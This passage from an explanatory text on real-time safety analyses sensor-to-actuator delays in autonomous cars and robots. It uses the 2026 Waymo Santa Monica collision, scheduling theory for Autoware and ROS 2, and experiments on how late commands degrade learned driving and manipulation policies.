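### Santa Monica, 2026

In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car with nobody inside responded much faster to a child but still hit her. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the nine-year-old got out of a car near her school at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. That car was the last of five queuing at a stop sign, and she crossed the road quickly through the gap between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, but its front right hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

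According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the 17 mph but don't give the impact speed or braking rate. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the report Waymo had to file with the regulator, lists a speed of 6 mph but doesn't state when the car was travelling at that speed. Both figures come from Waymo, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

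If the car braked at 7 m/s², the rate assumed for Tempe, slowing from 17 to 6 mph took 3.6 metres and 0.7 seconds. A full stop from 17 mph takes 4.1 metres, so the car needed about half a metre more. It covers that distance in roughly 70 milliseconds at 17 mph, so it would have stopped before reaching her if the brakes had acted that much earlier.

This result depends on the assumed braking. At 5 m/s² the brakes would have had to act about 95 milliseconds earlier, and at 9 m/s² about 50. Both times are shorter than the 100 milliseconds between images from a camera that takes ten a second. If Waymo's account is accurate, the car promptly detected the girl and recognised what she was, but she appeared so close that even a very short delay mattered.

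The car would also have stopped in time if it had been travelling about 1 mph slower, at just under 16 mph, and the brakes had acted at the same point on the road. This holds for any constant rate of braking, because the rate cancels out of the calculation. The speed limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. At 15 mph, with braking at 7 m/s², the car would have stopped about 40 centimetres short of the girl.

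Waymo presents the crash as evidence that its system is safer than a person. It claims, based on a peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The statement does not name the model, which is probably related to the framework for drivers' response times that Waymo announced in *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022). If the human braked as hard as the car did, hitting her at 14 mph would mean braking about 0.3 seconds later. That is a plausible difference between a computer and an attentive person, and it matters a good deal for injury because a car moving at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

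However, the comparison assumes that the human driver would have been in the same place at the same speed, and an attentive driver might have been going slower. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA wants to know whether the car was appropriately cautious under those conditions. On the assumptions above, a person who reacted 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo car but approached at just under 12 mph would also have avoided the girl. Waymo's claim can therefore be correct about the last second even if the car should have been going slower beforehand.

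Knowing when to be cautious is also harder for a learned component than responding to the emergency itself. Once the girl emerged, the car had a visible object to detect. To slow down sooner, it would have had to treat the SUV, the time of day and the children nearby as signs that somebody might run out. Engineers could write a rule for this, such as a lower speed near schools at drop-off time. This rule would not have required detecting the girl, but it would slow every trip past the school at that time to prevent a rare event.

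Neither NTSB nor NHTSA has published a conclusion. In September 2026, NTSB's page on the crash still listed all aspects as under investigation. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 28 January, and a Straits Times report dated 9 November mentioned the inquiry but gave no outcome. NHTSA has asked Waymo for recordings that could be used to check the arithmetic above, including the car's speed and acceleration and the paths its software predicted for people nearby. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

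### Robots near people

Injuries from robots are harder to analyse because investigators rarely publish a timeline as detailed as the one from Tempe. In November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea killed a technician who was inspecting its sensor. Early press reports, citing the authorities, said the robot had mistaken him for a box of vegetables. That resembles a confidently wrong classification, but the reports did not establish whether the recognition software was learned or what the robot's sensors recorded. A missing safeguard around the arm may have mattered just as much. Anyone working within reach of a gripper needs the arm's power to be off, because there may be no time to correct a mistake once the gripper starts to close.

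Timing played a clearer role at a chess tournament in Moscow in 2022, where a robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger. The organisers said the boy had moved before the robot finished its turn. By that account, the injury could have happened without a learned component failing. The arm followed a sequence that was safe only if the child waited, and it evidently did not detect his hand in time to stop.

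Robots in public places can also cause disputes that could be settled only with the robots' data. In 2016 a security robot knocked down a toddler at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. His parents said it ran over his foot and kept going. Its maker, Knightscope, said the robot swerved, the boy ran into it, and it then stopped. A bystander would struggle to tell whether a robot had detected the boy late or had detected him promptly but been unable to avoid him, though the first problem would call for a better detector and the second for a lower speed.

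Videos of humanoid robots falling or striking out near people show the movement, but not whether the controller acted on old data or a bad command, or whether a motor failed. A rigid body 1.7 metres tall that starts to topple from a slight lean hits the floor in little more than a second, and may land on anyone within about 1.7 metres. If the perception system takes half a second to detect a person, the robot has much less time to plan a step or fall in another direction.

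### Spills, groundings and spray

No publicly documented chemical release, oil spill or pesticide incident appears to have been traced to a learned component's mistake. This is weak evidence of safety, since many plants still use conventional controllers for protection and investigations may not record which software was learned. For now, the environmental examples are conventional accidents that show how such harm can occur, and hazards inferred from calculations.

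The fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 shows how much damage an outdated reading can do. A level gauge stuck while a petrol tank was filling, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow failed. The control room had ample time to stop the flow, but its display kept showing the level at which the gauge had stuck. The tank overflowed about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, and the vapour exploded. Fuel and firefighting chemicals contaminated the groundwater.

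A learned component could reproduce this fault in a less obvious form. Some plants use models to estimate a quantity from other measurements when a direct sensor is slow or expensive. The solvent tank described earlier overflows after 10 minutes, and its shut-off valve should have closed after 5. Suppose a model trained mostly on normal operation replaces the tank's level sensor and takes 4 minutes longer than the sensor to register the abnormal rise. The valve then closes after 9 minutes, which still prevents the overflow but cuts the margin from 5 minutes to 1. An operator might question a stuck gauge because its reading stays flat, but the model's estimate could keep changing in a believable way.

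Ships can also run out of time, even though they move slowly. A vessel travelling at 10 knots, or about 5 metres per second, will reach a reef 1,500 metres ahead in nearly five minutes. If it needs 600 metres to turn away, that leaves about three minutes to decide. A classifier that alternates between "wave" and "rock" can waste those minutes, just as Uber's software wasted its four seconds. A crew member or a second sensor has more time to resolve the confusion than in a car, provided that the software reports it early. If the ship runs aground and a fuel tank breaks open, the spill may pollute the coast for years.

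Crop sprayers have deadlines closer to a car's. Some use cameras and neural networks to find weeds and open a nozzle over each one. If a sprayer moves at 5 metres per second and its camera looks one metre ahead of the nozzles, the system has 0.2 seconds to recognise the weed and open the valve. A result that comes 50 milliseconds late puts the herbicide 25 centimetres beyond the weed. In the middle of a field, this error mostly wastes herbicide and leaves a weed alive, so the deadline is soft. The deadline becomes hard beside a stream, because a nozzle that closes 0.2 seconds late sprays for another metre, possibly into the water.

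## Bounding the time from sensor to actuator

The sprayer beside the stream had 0.2 seconds to recognise a weed and move its valve. To show that a machine will always meet such a deadline, engineers calculate an upper limit on its delay. They find the longest time each program can run, add the time it may spend waiting for other programs, and combine these delays along the path from sensor to actuator. Every step relies on assumptions about the software and the computer, and most of these are hard to meet in automated cars.

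### How long one program can run

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run on given hardware, not counting interruptions by other programs. One way to find it is static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. The tool finds the longest path through the program, including the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, and uses a model of the processor to calculate how long that path would take. Where the processor's behaviour is uncertain, the tool assumes the slower case. The resulting limit is safe if the model is right, but it may be far longer than any real run.

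Many engineers estimate a program's worst-case execution time by running it repeatedly, taking the longest time they see and adding a margin, often 20%. They use 20% mostly out of habit, and the tests may never run the slowest path.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, includes a program that locates the car by comparing each scan from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, with a stored map. The program shifts the scan slightly, checks the fit and repeats until the position settles, and its running time varies enormously with its input. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (Takano, 2026) limits this work in a rewritten version. The new program accepts at most 2,000 points per scan and compares each with at most 64 places on the map, once at the start and again after each of up to 30 adjustments. A scan therefore needs at most 2,000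 × 64 × 31 = 3,968,000 comparisons.

Takano, an engineer at the self-driving company TIER IV, then built artificial inputs to make the program as slow as possible, and one of them reached the ceiling exactly. On one core of a laptop processor, the original C++ program typically took 32 milliseconds on the easiest input and up to 988 on the hardest. The new Rust version ranged from 8 to 611. A new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds. The slowest inputs used unrealistic maps and settings, but an input that followed Autoware's normal rules and settings still took up to 193 milliseconds in C++ and 66 in Rust.

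Ordinary driving gives little warning of this. When Takano replayed a 57-minute drive through Istanbul, the C++ program, running on four threads, typically took about 18 milliseconds per scan. It exceeded 100 milliseconds on only three or four of the 34,375 scans in each run.

Limiting the number of comparisons also doesn't guarantee a limit on time, because running time depends on the processor and on memory requests. One of the hard inputs took the Rust version 0.6 seconds on the laptop processor and 9.9 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer. The C++ program requests new memory about 11 times per point in each round, and any of these requests can stall. Takano removed them from the Rust version but doesn't claim a guaranteed time limit for it, and the study has not yet been peer-reviewed.

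### Waiting for other programs

A program rarely has a processor to itself. Its response time runs from its release, the moment it is ready to start, to its completion, including any time it spends waiting. In a common arrangement, each task has a fixed priority, and a more important task interrupts a less important one as soon as it is ready. The worst-case response time R of a task is then the smallest solution of

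R = C + Σ⌈R/T⌉C.

The first C is the task's own worst-case execution time. The sum covers every higher-priority task, and inside it C is that task's worst-case execution time and T is its period (the time between its releases). The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number, so ⌈R/T⌉ is the number of times the higher-priority task can start before the lower-priority one finishes.

Suppose three tasks share one processor core, with the most important at the top of the table. Each must finish before its next run is due. The execution times are illustrative. The periods follow Autoware's timing as described in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026), where localisation has a 20-millisecond deadline and timers start control every 30 milliseconds and perception every 100.

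| Task | Execution time | Period | Worst-case response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 8 ms | 20 ms | 8 ms |
| Control | 5 ms | 30 ms | 13 ms |
| Perception | 35 ms | 100 ms | 90 ms |

R appears on both sides of the formula, so engineers solve it by repetition. Perception alone needs 35 milliseconds. In that time localisation can start twice, at 8 milliseconds per run, and control can start twice, at 5 milliseconds per run, so the total becomes 35 + 16 + 10 = 61. In 61 milliseconds localisation can start four times and control three times, so the total rises to 35 + 32 + 15 = 82. In 82 milliseconds localisation can start five times and control still three, which gives 35 + 40 + 15 = 90. Neither can start again within 90 milliseconds, so the calculation ends with R at 90 milliseconds, 10 milliseconds below the deadline.

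If a crowded crossing raises perception's execution time to 42 milliseconds, the same steps give 76, 89, 97, 102 and 110, so perception misses its deadline although the processor is only 98.7% busy. Seven extra milliseconds of work delay the result by 20 because localisation and control each interrupt perception one more time. If every image took 42 milliseconds and all three tasks started together, one image in three would be late. An engineer who checked only for spare processor capacity would not notice the problem.

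Earliest-deadline-first scheduling, which always runs the task with the nearest deadline, would work in this case. If the processor can interrupt tasks freely, all three tasks will meet every deadline as long as the total load stays at or below 100%. But if perception takes 44 milliseconds, the load exceeds 100% and any of the tasks could be late, including control. With fixed priorities, localisation and control would still finish within 8 and 13 milliseconds, and only perception would be late.

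The formula also assumes that tasks become ready on schedule. *Exact Polynomial Time Algorithm for the Response Time Analysis of Harmonic Tasks* (2019) uses a version that allows for delays. It replaces R/T with (R + J)/T, where J is the longest delay before a more important task becomes ready. If localisation can be up to 12 milliseconds late, perception's response time rises from 90 to 103 milliseconds, even with its original workload, because a late run of localisation followed by punctual ones interrupts perception more often in the same amount of time.

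### From one task to the whole chain

Even if every task in the table meets its deadline, the car can take much longer than 100 milliseconds to respond to a pedestrian. Perception and control run on separate timers, and each uses the latest data available when it starts. Suppose the pedestrian steps out just after perception has read an image. Up to 100 milliseconds pass before perception's next run, which takes up to 90 to finish. If control has just read its input, the new result waits up to 30 milliseconds for the next run of control, which takes up to 13. Leaving out planning and the brakes, the total is

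100 + 90 + 30 + 13 = 233 milliseconds.

At 50 km/h, the car travels 3.2 metres in that time. The response times account for only 103 milliseconds. The other 130 are spent waiting for the timers, and a faster processor would not shorten that wait. Starting control as soon as perception has a result would shorten it by up to 30 milliseconds. The car that had to begin braking within 0.45 seconds for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead would have about 0.22 seconds left for planning and for the brakes to engage.

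The chain's reaction time is the time from an event to the first actuator response that takes the event into account. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) also measures it from an event that occurs immediately after a sensor sample, since that event waits longest for the next sample.

Data age, for the same chain, is how old the sensor data behind a command is when the command takes effect. In the example, control may use a perception result until the next one replaces it, up to 190 milliseconds after perception read the image. Control then takes up to 13 milliseconds, so a new command can be based on data 203 milliseconds old. *Optimizing Logical Execution Time Model for Both Determinism and Low Latency* (2023) defines data age more broadly, as the longest time that a sensor event influences the system. This adds the 30 milliseconds until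 another command replaces the old one, so the total is again 233 milliseconds. Sobhani and Kim (2025), in *Modeling and Scheduling of Fusion Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite a recent finding that the maximum reaction time and maximum data age are equivalent.

A car also has to combine data from sensors that take measurements at different rates. Sobhani and Kim call the gap between the oldest and newest sensor data used to produce an output the time disparity. If a camera image is 100 milliseconds older than the lidar scan it is combined with, the same pedestrian can appear in two places.

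How a component combines its inputs affects both the delay and the workload. Autoware's lidar matcher runs on a timer and uses whatever has arrived. The component that merges tracked objects waits for all its inputs, so the slowest one delays the rest. The one that predicts when something will hide a traffic light runs whenever any input changes. If one input arrives ten times a second and another five times, a component that waits for both runs five times a second, while one that responds to either runs about 15 times. According to Sobhani and Kim, earlier analyses each covered only one of these patterns, so an engineer who applied one of those analyses to the whole car could badly misjudge how busy its processors would be.

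### Why Autoware fits the theory poorly

Yano and Azumi argue that Autoware breaks several assumptions behind this kind of analysis, most obviously that each task has a known, fairly steady execution time. In a car, execution time depends on the number of nearby objects and the density of the lidar points. A limit long enough for every possible scene may be too long to use, and the longest measured time plus a margin may be too short. Takano's results support this. The C++ matcher usually took 18 milliseconds on the Istanbul drive but more than ten times as long on the input built within Autoware's normal rules, although that test used a single core.

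The formula counts only interruptions by more important tasks on the same processor, but much of the computing happens elsewhere. Neural networks usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once, and several tasks may compete for it. Processor cores also share memory, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another without interrupting it. If a logging program is filling the shared memory with data, the formula gives a response time that is too short.

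The way Autoware's parts communicate also makes its timing harder to bound. Autoware runs on the robot software framework ROS 2, which lets a task send its result at any point during its run, whereas the theory assumes that results appear when the task finishes. The messaging software also runs background work on the same cores, which the usual models leave out. The scheduler controls when each small piece of code runs, but the deadline that protects the pedestrian applies to the whole path from sensor to brakes.

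Yano and Azumi survey other people's work and list open problems, but they don't measure how often the theory fails. Both have ties to TIER IV. Still, they describe specific features of widely used software, and the experiments on graphics processors described below confirm at least part of their argument. They accept that a car will occasionally miss a deadline and therefore needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, that is guaranteed to run when it does.

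### What better scheduling has gained

Some of the delay comes from how ROS 2 schedules tasks. Its default scheduler gathers the tasks that are ready, runs the whole batch without interruption, and only then checks for new ones. An urgent task that becomes ready just after the scheduler gathers a batch has to wait for the whole batch to finish. If the task's timer goes off twice during that wait, ROS 2 runs the task only once.

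*Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (Teper, Bell and colleagues, 2024) builds on a newer scheduler, added to ROS 2 in 2023, that looks for new work after every task. With small changes to this scheduler, an urgent task waits for at most one lower-priority task that is already running, and engineers can apply established results for tasks that run without interruption. But even one wait can be too long. If the three tasks in the example shared this scheduler, localisation might wait 35 milliseconds for perception and miss its 20-millisecond deadline. The designer would then have to split perception into shorter pieces or run it on another core.

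Teper and colleagues worked mainly with simple tasks and chains. Bell, Teper and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS 2 Graphs on Uniprocessor*, extended the method to software whose data paths branch and merge. Their scheduler orders timer-driven tasks by priority, and a task triggered by a message inherits the priority of the task that sent it. They proved that the scheduler always picks the most urgent task available, then tested it on one core of a Raspberry Pi 4. For artificial workloads of about 50%, 70% and 90%, the measured response times closely matched the predicted limits. At 90% with fixed priorities, the system missed deadlines, as the analysis had predicted.

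Bell and colleagues also ran a benchmark that imitates Autoware's structure, in which data travels from two lidars to a component that estimates collisions. The reported worst case fell below 25 milliseconds, 63% better than with the default scheduler, which already met the benchmark's 100-millisecond deadline. However, this worst case is the 99.7th percentile, which they used to exclude rare delays from the operating system. In a ten-minute test at ten scans a second, that leaves out the slowest 18 or so of 6,000 responses, which matter most if the deadline is hard.

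The scheduler also needs a message queue that delivers the newest message first, and Bell and colleagues know of no ROS 2 messaging software that offers one. The benchmark avoided this problem because it never had more than one message waiting. The results are good evidence that better scheduling can remove a large delay, but they don't cover a full driving system with several cores and a graphics processor.

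Graphics processors are harder to schedule because manufacturers keep much of the software that controls them closed. A neural network sends the chip a long series of small jobs, and a job that has started can block a more urgent one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *UrgenGo* by running a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same chip. Sharing the chip increased the camera detector's 95th-percentile response time by about 30%, even though that detector had the higher priority.

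UrgenGo, their system, intercepts jobs on their way to the graphics processor and estimates how urgent each one is:

urgency = 1/(time left until the deadline − estimated work left).

A task with 40 milliseconds of work and 50 milliseconds until its deadline has 10 milliseconds to spare and an urgency of 0.1. A task with 5 milliseconds of work and 30 milliseconds until its deadline has 25 milliseconds to spare and an urgency of 0.04. UrgenGo therefore prioritises the first task, although its deadline is later. It reserves the chip's highest priority for the most urgent tasks and briefly delays jobs that might interfere with them.

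Zhu and colleagues developed 11 chains of tasks with a self-driving company and installed the system on a bus. Most tests replayed two weeks of recorded sensor data in ten-minute runs, so that every scheduler ran under the same conditions. The main tests used ten of the chains, some with deadlines of 120 milliseconds and the rest with 60. When data arrived at 90% of the normal rate, UrgenGo missed 3.8% of deadlines, 61% fewer than the best competing scheduler and 79% fewer than the graphics processor's standard software. At the normal rate, it missed between 6% and 7%. In a two-hour live test, it missed 48% fewer deadlines than the same competitor.

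That is a substantial improvement but far from a guarantee. For a chain that normally runs every 150 milliseconds, a 3.8% miss rate at the reduced rate means a late result about every four seconds. The percentage also averages over all the chains, including one that only recalibrates sensors, so it doesn't measure how often the tasks that protect pedestrians were late. Zhu and colleagues treat the deadlines as soft, and their results support use with soft deadlines.

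Another option is to isolate critical programs from less important ones. Ali, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this in *On the Necessity of Real-Time Principles in GPU-Driven Autonomous Robots* by flying a simulated drone through a forest while up to ten other programs competed for its graphics processor. With the standard Linux scheduler, crashes per hour rose markedly as they added programs. With TimeWall, which reserves regular time slots for the flight software, the crash rate stayed roughly steady. With only a few competing programs, though, the drone crashed slightly more often with TimeWall than without it, because the flight software could run only in its own slots.

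TimeWall lets a task use the graphics processor only if it will finish before its slot ends. Someone therefore has to state in advance how long each use can take, which again requires finding a worst-case execution time.

### Putting a probability on the limit

When a single worst-case time is unavailable or too long to be useful, engineers can estimate how often a program will exceed a given time, an approach known as probabilistic worst-case execution time. For example, a program might take longer than 80 milliseconds in at most one run in a billion, which at ten runs a second is at most about once every 28,000 hours. Yano and Azumi favour such limits because designers can match them to the failure rate that the safety goal allows.

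Engineers rarely have a billion measurements, so they extrapolate using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large values. They might take the slowest 5% of several thousand runs, fit a curve to how quickly the longer times become rarer, and extend it to estimate the time that only one run in a billion would exceed. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) reviews earlier work which found that execution times can follow any of three types of extreme value distribution, and that assuming just one can give an unsafe limit. Engineers can instead fit a general formula that includes all three.

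Programs that can take different paths are harder to analyze. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) argues that the times for a single path may follow one well-behaved distribution, but that this does not hold across different paths. If a vehicle were tested only on quiet roads, the fitted distribution might describe those runs well but give no information about the code that runs when the vehicle is in a crowd.

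The standard method also assumes that measurements are independent, meaning that one slow run doesn't make another more likely. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so delays can cluster, just as a detector can miss the same person in several images in a row. If a crowd makes one result late, the next dozen may be late too.

Takano checked whether the measurements were independent before extrapolating. The correlation between nearby measurements reached 0.74, compared with about 0.03 for independent data, even though each series repeated a single input on an isolated processor core. Takano therefore rejected the extrapolation and reported only the longest times observed. Bootstrapping, one proposed remedy, draws many random samples from the measurements already taken. This can make the statistics easier to handle, but late results remain just as likely to occur together on the road.

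Test conditions also have to represent those in operation. The usual advice is to control the conditions during testing and work out how they compare with real use, but the comparison can be surprising. When Takano moved the same C++ program from an isolated core to ordinary Linux scheduling, its longest times fell by up to 23%, while those of the Rust version hardly changed. An engineer could not have corrected both sets of measurements with a single safety factor. (How many measurements a given failure rate requires is a separate problem.)

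Yano and Azumi favour probabilistic limits, but they also object that treating a crowded crossing as a chance event misrepresents the risk, because most of a car's workload is fixed once it is in a particular scene. They propose calculating the workload directly from the scene and using probability only for the remaining variation, such as delays from shared memory. They say how to do this is still an open problem, but a simple example shows the advantage.

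With fixed priorities, perception in the three-task example meets its 100-millisecond deadline if its execution time is at most 40 milliseconds. Suppose it needs 20 milliseconds plus half a millisecond for each object, and other variation adds more than 2 milliseconds only once in a billion runs. With up to 36 objects, perception then misses its deadline at most once in a billion runs. If the car counts more than 36, it can slow down or leave distant objects for later before perception runs late.

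## What happens when a learned controller acts late

If perception runs late, a car's steering and brakes keep following the last command they received, which was meant for a position the car has already left. This lengthens the stopping distance. It also makes ordinary driving less accurate, because the controller constantly corrects small errors, and a late correction can make an error larger.

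Suppose the delivery robot is running 10 centimetres to the left of its planned line. Ten times a second, its controller measures the error and steers to remove half of it. If a correction takes effect d cycles late, the error changes from one cycle to the next by

e(next) = e(now) − ½·e(d cycles ago).

Without delay, the error shrinks to 5 centimetres, then 2.5, then 1.25. With a delay, the robot goes on correcting an error it has already removed, so it crosses the line and has to come back. (The figures are illustrative.)

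| Delay | First swing to the right | Next swing to the left |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | none |
| 100 ms | 2.5 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 200 ms | 7.5 cm | 5.6 cm |
| 300 ms | 12.5 cm | 15 cm |

With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the robot's swings die out, but at 300 they grow until it leaves the pavement. A gentler controller that removed a quarter of the error each time would settle even with the 300-millisecond delay. Without any delay, it would take more than twice as long as the original controller to correct the same error.

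Engineers can design for a delay they know. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, give the standard model:

x[k+1] = Φx[k] + Γ₁u[k−1] + Γ₀u[k].

x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and u is the command. Φ describes how the state changes by itself, Γ₁ the effect of the old command while the new one is delayed, and Γ₀ the effect of the new command for the rest of the cycle. An engineer can then choose a controller that accounts for the old command's effect. Some systems hold every command until the start of the next cycle to keep the delay constant.

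A neural network that turns images directly into commands has no such equation to adjust. Unless its training included the delay, its command suits the moment when the camera took the image. Its training examples may come mostly from cars near the middle of their lane. Late steering can carry the car towards the kerb at an angle that few or no examples cover, and the network's next command may then be wrong as well as late. A wrong command takes the car even further from the situations in the training data.

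### A simulated car with late commands

Weng and Yun measured the effect of delay in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their network produced steering, throttle and brake commands from a single camera image and the car's speed. It drove four routes, two in a town from its original training and two in a town new to it. It drove each route once at each of three traffic levels, from empty streets to 20 vehicles and about 27 pedestrians, which made 12 runs per setting. To add a delay, the simulator kept applying the previous command for a fixed time before switching to the new one.

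The tests covered two versions of the network, each with two image sizes. With delays up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 11 of the 12 routes in every setting and collided in at most three runs. At 150 milliseconds, collisions rose sharply and completions began to fall. At 200 milliseconds, the car completed at most one of the 12 routes and collided in 83% to 100% of runs.

Completing a route is a poor measure of safety, because the car can hit something and still reach the end. In one setting with a delay of 150 milliseconds, the car completed 11 of 12 routes but collided in seven. It also crossed lane markings about 67 times per route, compared with 10 at 100 milliseconds.

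The difference between 11 completed routes and one is much too large to be chance, but 12 runs provide little evidence about rare failures. A car that fails on one route in five would still complete all 12 about 7% of the time. The results also come from one driving policy in a simulator with fixed delays, and Weng and Yun list varying delays as an open problem.

At delays of 100 milliseconds and above, Weng and Yun also lengthened the time between commands to match the delay. With a 200-millisecond delay, the network therefore issued five commands a second instead of 20, and each stayed in force until its image was about 400 milliseconds old. The collapse could have come from the delay, the less frequent commands or both, so 150 milliseconds isn't a general limit for learned drivers.

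### Sharper images or faster answers

A vision network runs faster on smaller images. The computation is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so an image three quarters as wide and three quarters as high needs about 56% as much. But a distant traffic light may cover only a few pixels even at full resolution. When Weng and Yun reduced the images without changing the timing, the car ran more red lights, while its lane keeping hardly changed.

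They then tried switching between the two image sizes. The car normally used reduced images, switched to full ones within 5 metres of a traffic light, and switched back once it was more than 15 metres away. They assigned a longer delay to the full images and compared this car with cars that used one size throughout.

| Image size | Delay | Runs with a collision | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|
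| Reduced | 50 ms | 2 of 12 | 42 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 0 of 12 | 15 |
| Full | 100 ms | 1 of 12 | 14 |
| Reduced | 100 ms | 3 of 12 | 43 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 ms | 0 of 12 | 17 |
| Full | 150 ms | 7 of 12 | 18 |

The number of red-light violations depended almost entirely on image size. With full images, the extra 50 milliseconds of delay added only four violations but raised the number of runs with a collision from one to seven. Switching between image sizes clearly helped at the longer delay. At the shorter delay, it did about as well as always using full images, since a single collision in 12 runs could easily be chance.

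An oracle triggered the switch, using the car's exact distance from the next light, which the simulator supplied. Weng and Yun suggest that a real car could use a map instead. A map would work for permanent traffic lights, but it doesn't show temporary lights or a child between parked cars. The 5-metre trigger is also late. With a delay of 100 milliseconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car can stop within 5 metres only if it is going slower than about 28 km/h.

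### Robots that act in batches

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produces movements. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 openly available models on two computers small enough to fit in a robot. On Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, one answer took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds without optional speed-ups. On a comparable AMD computer, it took between 114 milliseconds and 17.9 seconds.

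Model size explained at most 15% of the variation in running time between models. The number of steps a model had to perform one after another mattered more. The slowest model writes out its movements as 208 pieces of text, one at a time, and took 53 times as long as a model of similar size that refines a whole sequence of movements in a few passes. Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning took about 91% of their time. For the four configurations whose output length depends on the scene, running time varied by 12% to 122% over 24 images from a single task, which makes a worst-case execution time harder to establish.

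An arm that needs a new command every 50 milliseconds can't wait for any of these models to run before each command, so each run produces a batch of future actions, called an action chunk. The models that Xu, Tan and colleagues tested produce between 5 and 50 actions per run. Averaged over each chunk, about half of the tested configurations were fast enough to produce 20 actions a second.

Keeping up in this sense doesn't mean reacting in time. Several of the models execute all 50 actions before they use another image, which takes 2.5 seconds at that rate. If someone reaches into the arm's path just after the camera takes an image, the arm carries on for the whole 2.5 seconds and then needs more time to compute a response. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, give the average age of the image behind an action as

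(H − 1)/2 + L,

where H is the number of actions executed from each batch and L is the computing delay, both counted in control cycles. With 50 actions of 50 milliseconds each, the average is more than 1.2 seconds even if the computer is infinitely fast. Shorter batches reduce this age, but each new batch may follow a different plan from the last, which makes the movement jerky.

The simplest robots stop and wait between batches of actions. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out that these pauses can cause errors as well as delays, because they make the robot move differently than it did in training. The alternative is to compute the next batch while the robot carries out the current one. But if the current batch takes the arm over an obstacle and the next one takes it underneath, switching halfway causes a sudden jolt, and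 averaging the two paths may steer the arm into the obstacle.

Real-time chunking fixes the actions that the robot will carry out before the new batch is ready, then generates the rest to follow on smoothly. Its developers tested it at the robotics company Physical Intelligence on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. The model took 76 milliseconds per batch, or 97 with real-time chunking, plus 10 to 20 for the network connection. Some trials added delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds. Over 480 trials, the robot with real-time chunking worked just as fast with the added delays as without them, while the robot that paused between batches became steadily slower. Under the added delays, two methods that averaged batches made the arms shake badly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

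This is good evidence that a delay need not make a robot clumsy, but it comes from tasks with objects that mostly stay still, such as shirts and candles. The robot can't respond to anything new during its fixed actions, which last about 0.32 seconds with the longest delay. If a hand appears just after the camera takes an image, the robot can take twice that long to respond, about 0.64 seconds, which is more than the 0.42 seconds that the person in the delivery robot's doorway had.

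Other researchers try to prepare the model for the delay. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated the delay during training, which removed the extra computing time and worked better than the original method at long delays in simulation. *FutureRTC* (2026) uses the old image and the actions already fixed to forecast the situation when the robot acts. The forecast can account for the robot's own movement, but not for a person who arrived after the image was taken.

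The remaining delay matters more when the target is moving. Wen and colleagues tested three models on moving objects in simulation, with 200 runs per condition. In one task, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 10 centimetres a second. With π0.5, a widely used model, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% when the robot paused between batches. Success at picking up a bowl from a moving support fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. When the targets were almost still, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success by only a few percentage points, so tests with stationary objects would not have revealed the problem.

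Pausing to compute caused some of the drop in success. In a third task, dropping a package into a moving basket, π0.5 succeeded 48.5% of the time with a 200-millisecond delay, and 81.5% of the time with the same delay when it computed during movement. The basket was 12 centimetres wide, so acting on old images mattered little. The bowl, by contrast, had to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and at 200 milliseconds no way of scheduling the computing consistently restored the original success rate.

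### When a missed deadline does no harm

A robot that usually gets its commands on time may cope with an occasional late one. Engineers can state how many it may miss with a weakly-hard constraint, which allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive cycles. (Some papers use m for the number that must be met instead.)

Suppose a two-wheeled robot balances by correcting its lean in every cycle. A command that arrives on time halves the lean. If a command is late, the motors do nothing and the lean grows by a fifth. The robot starts with a lean of 6 degrees or less and falls if it leans more than 10 degrees. (The figures are illustrative.) The constraint is at most two late commands in any four cycles.

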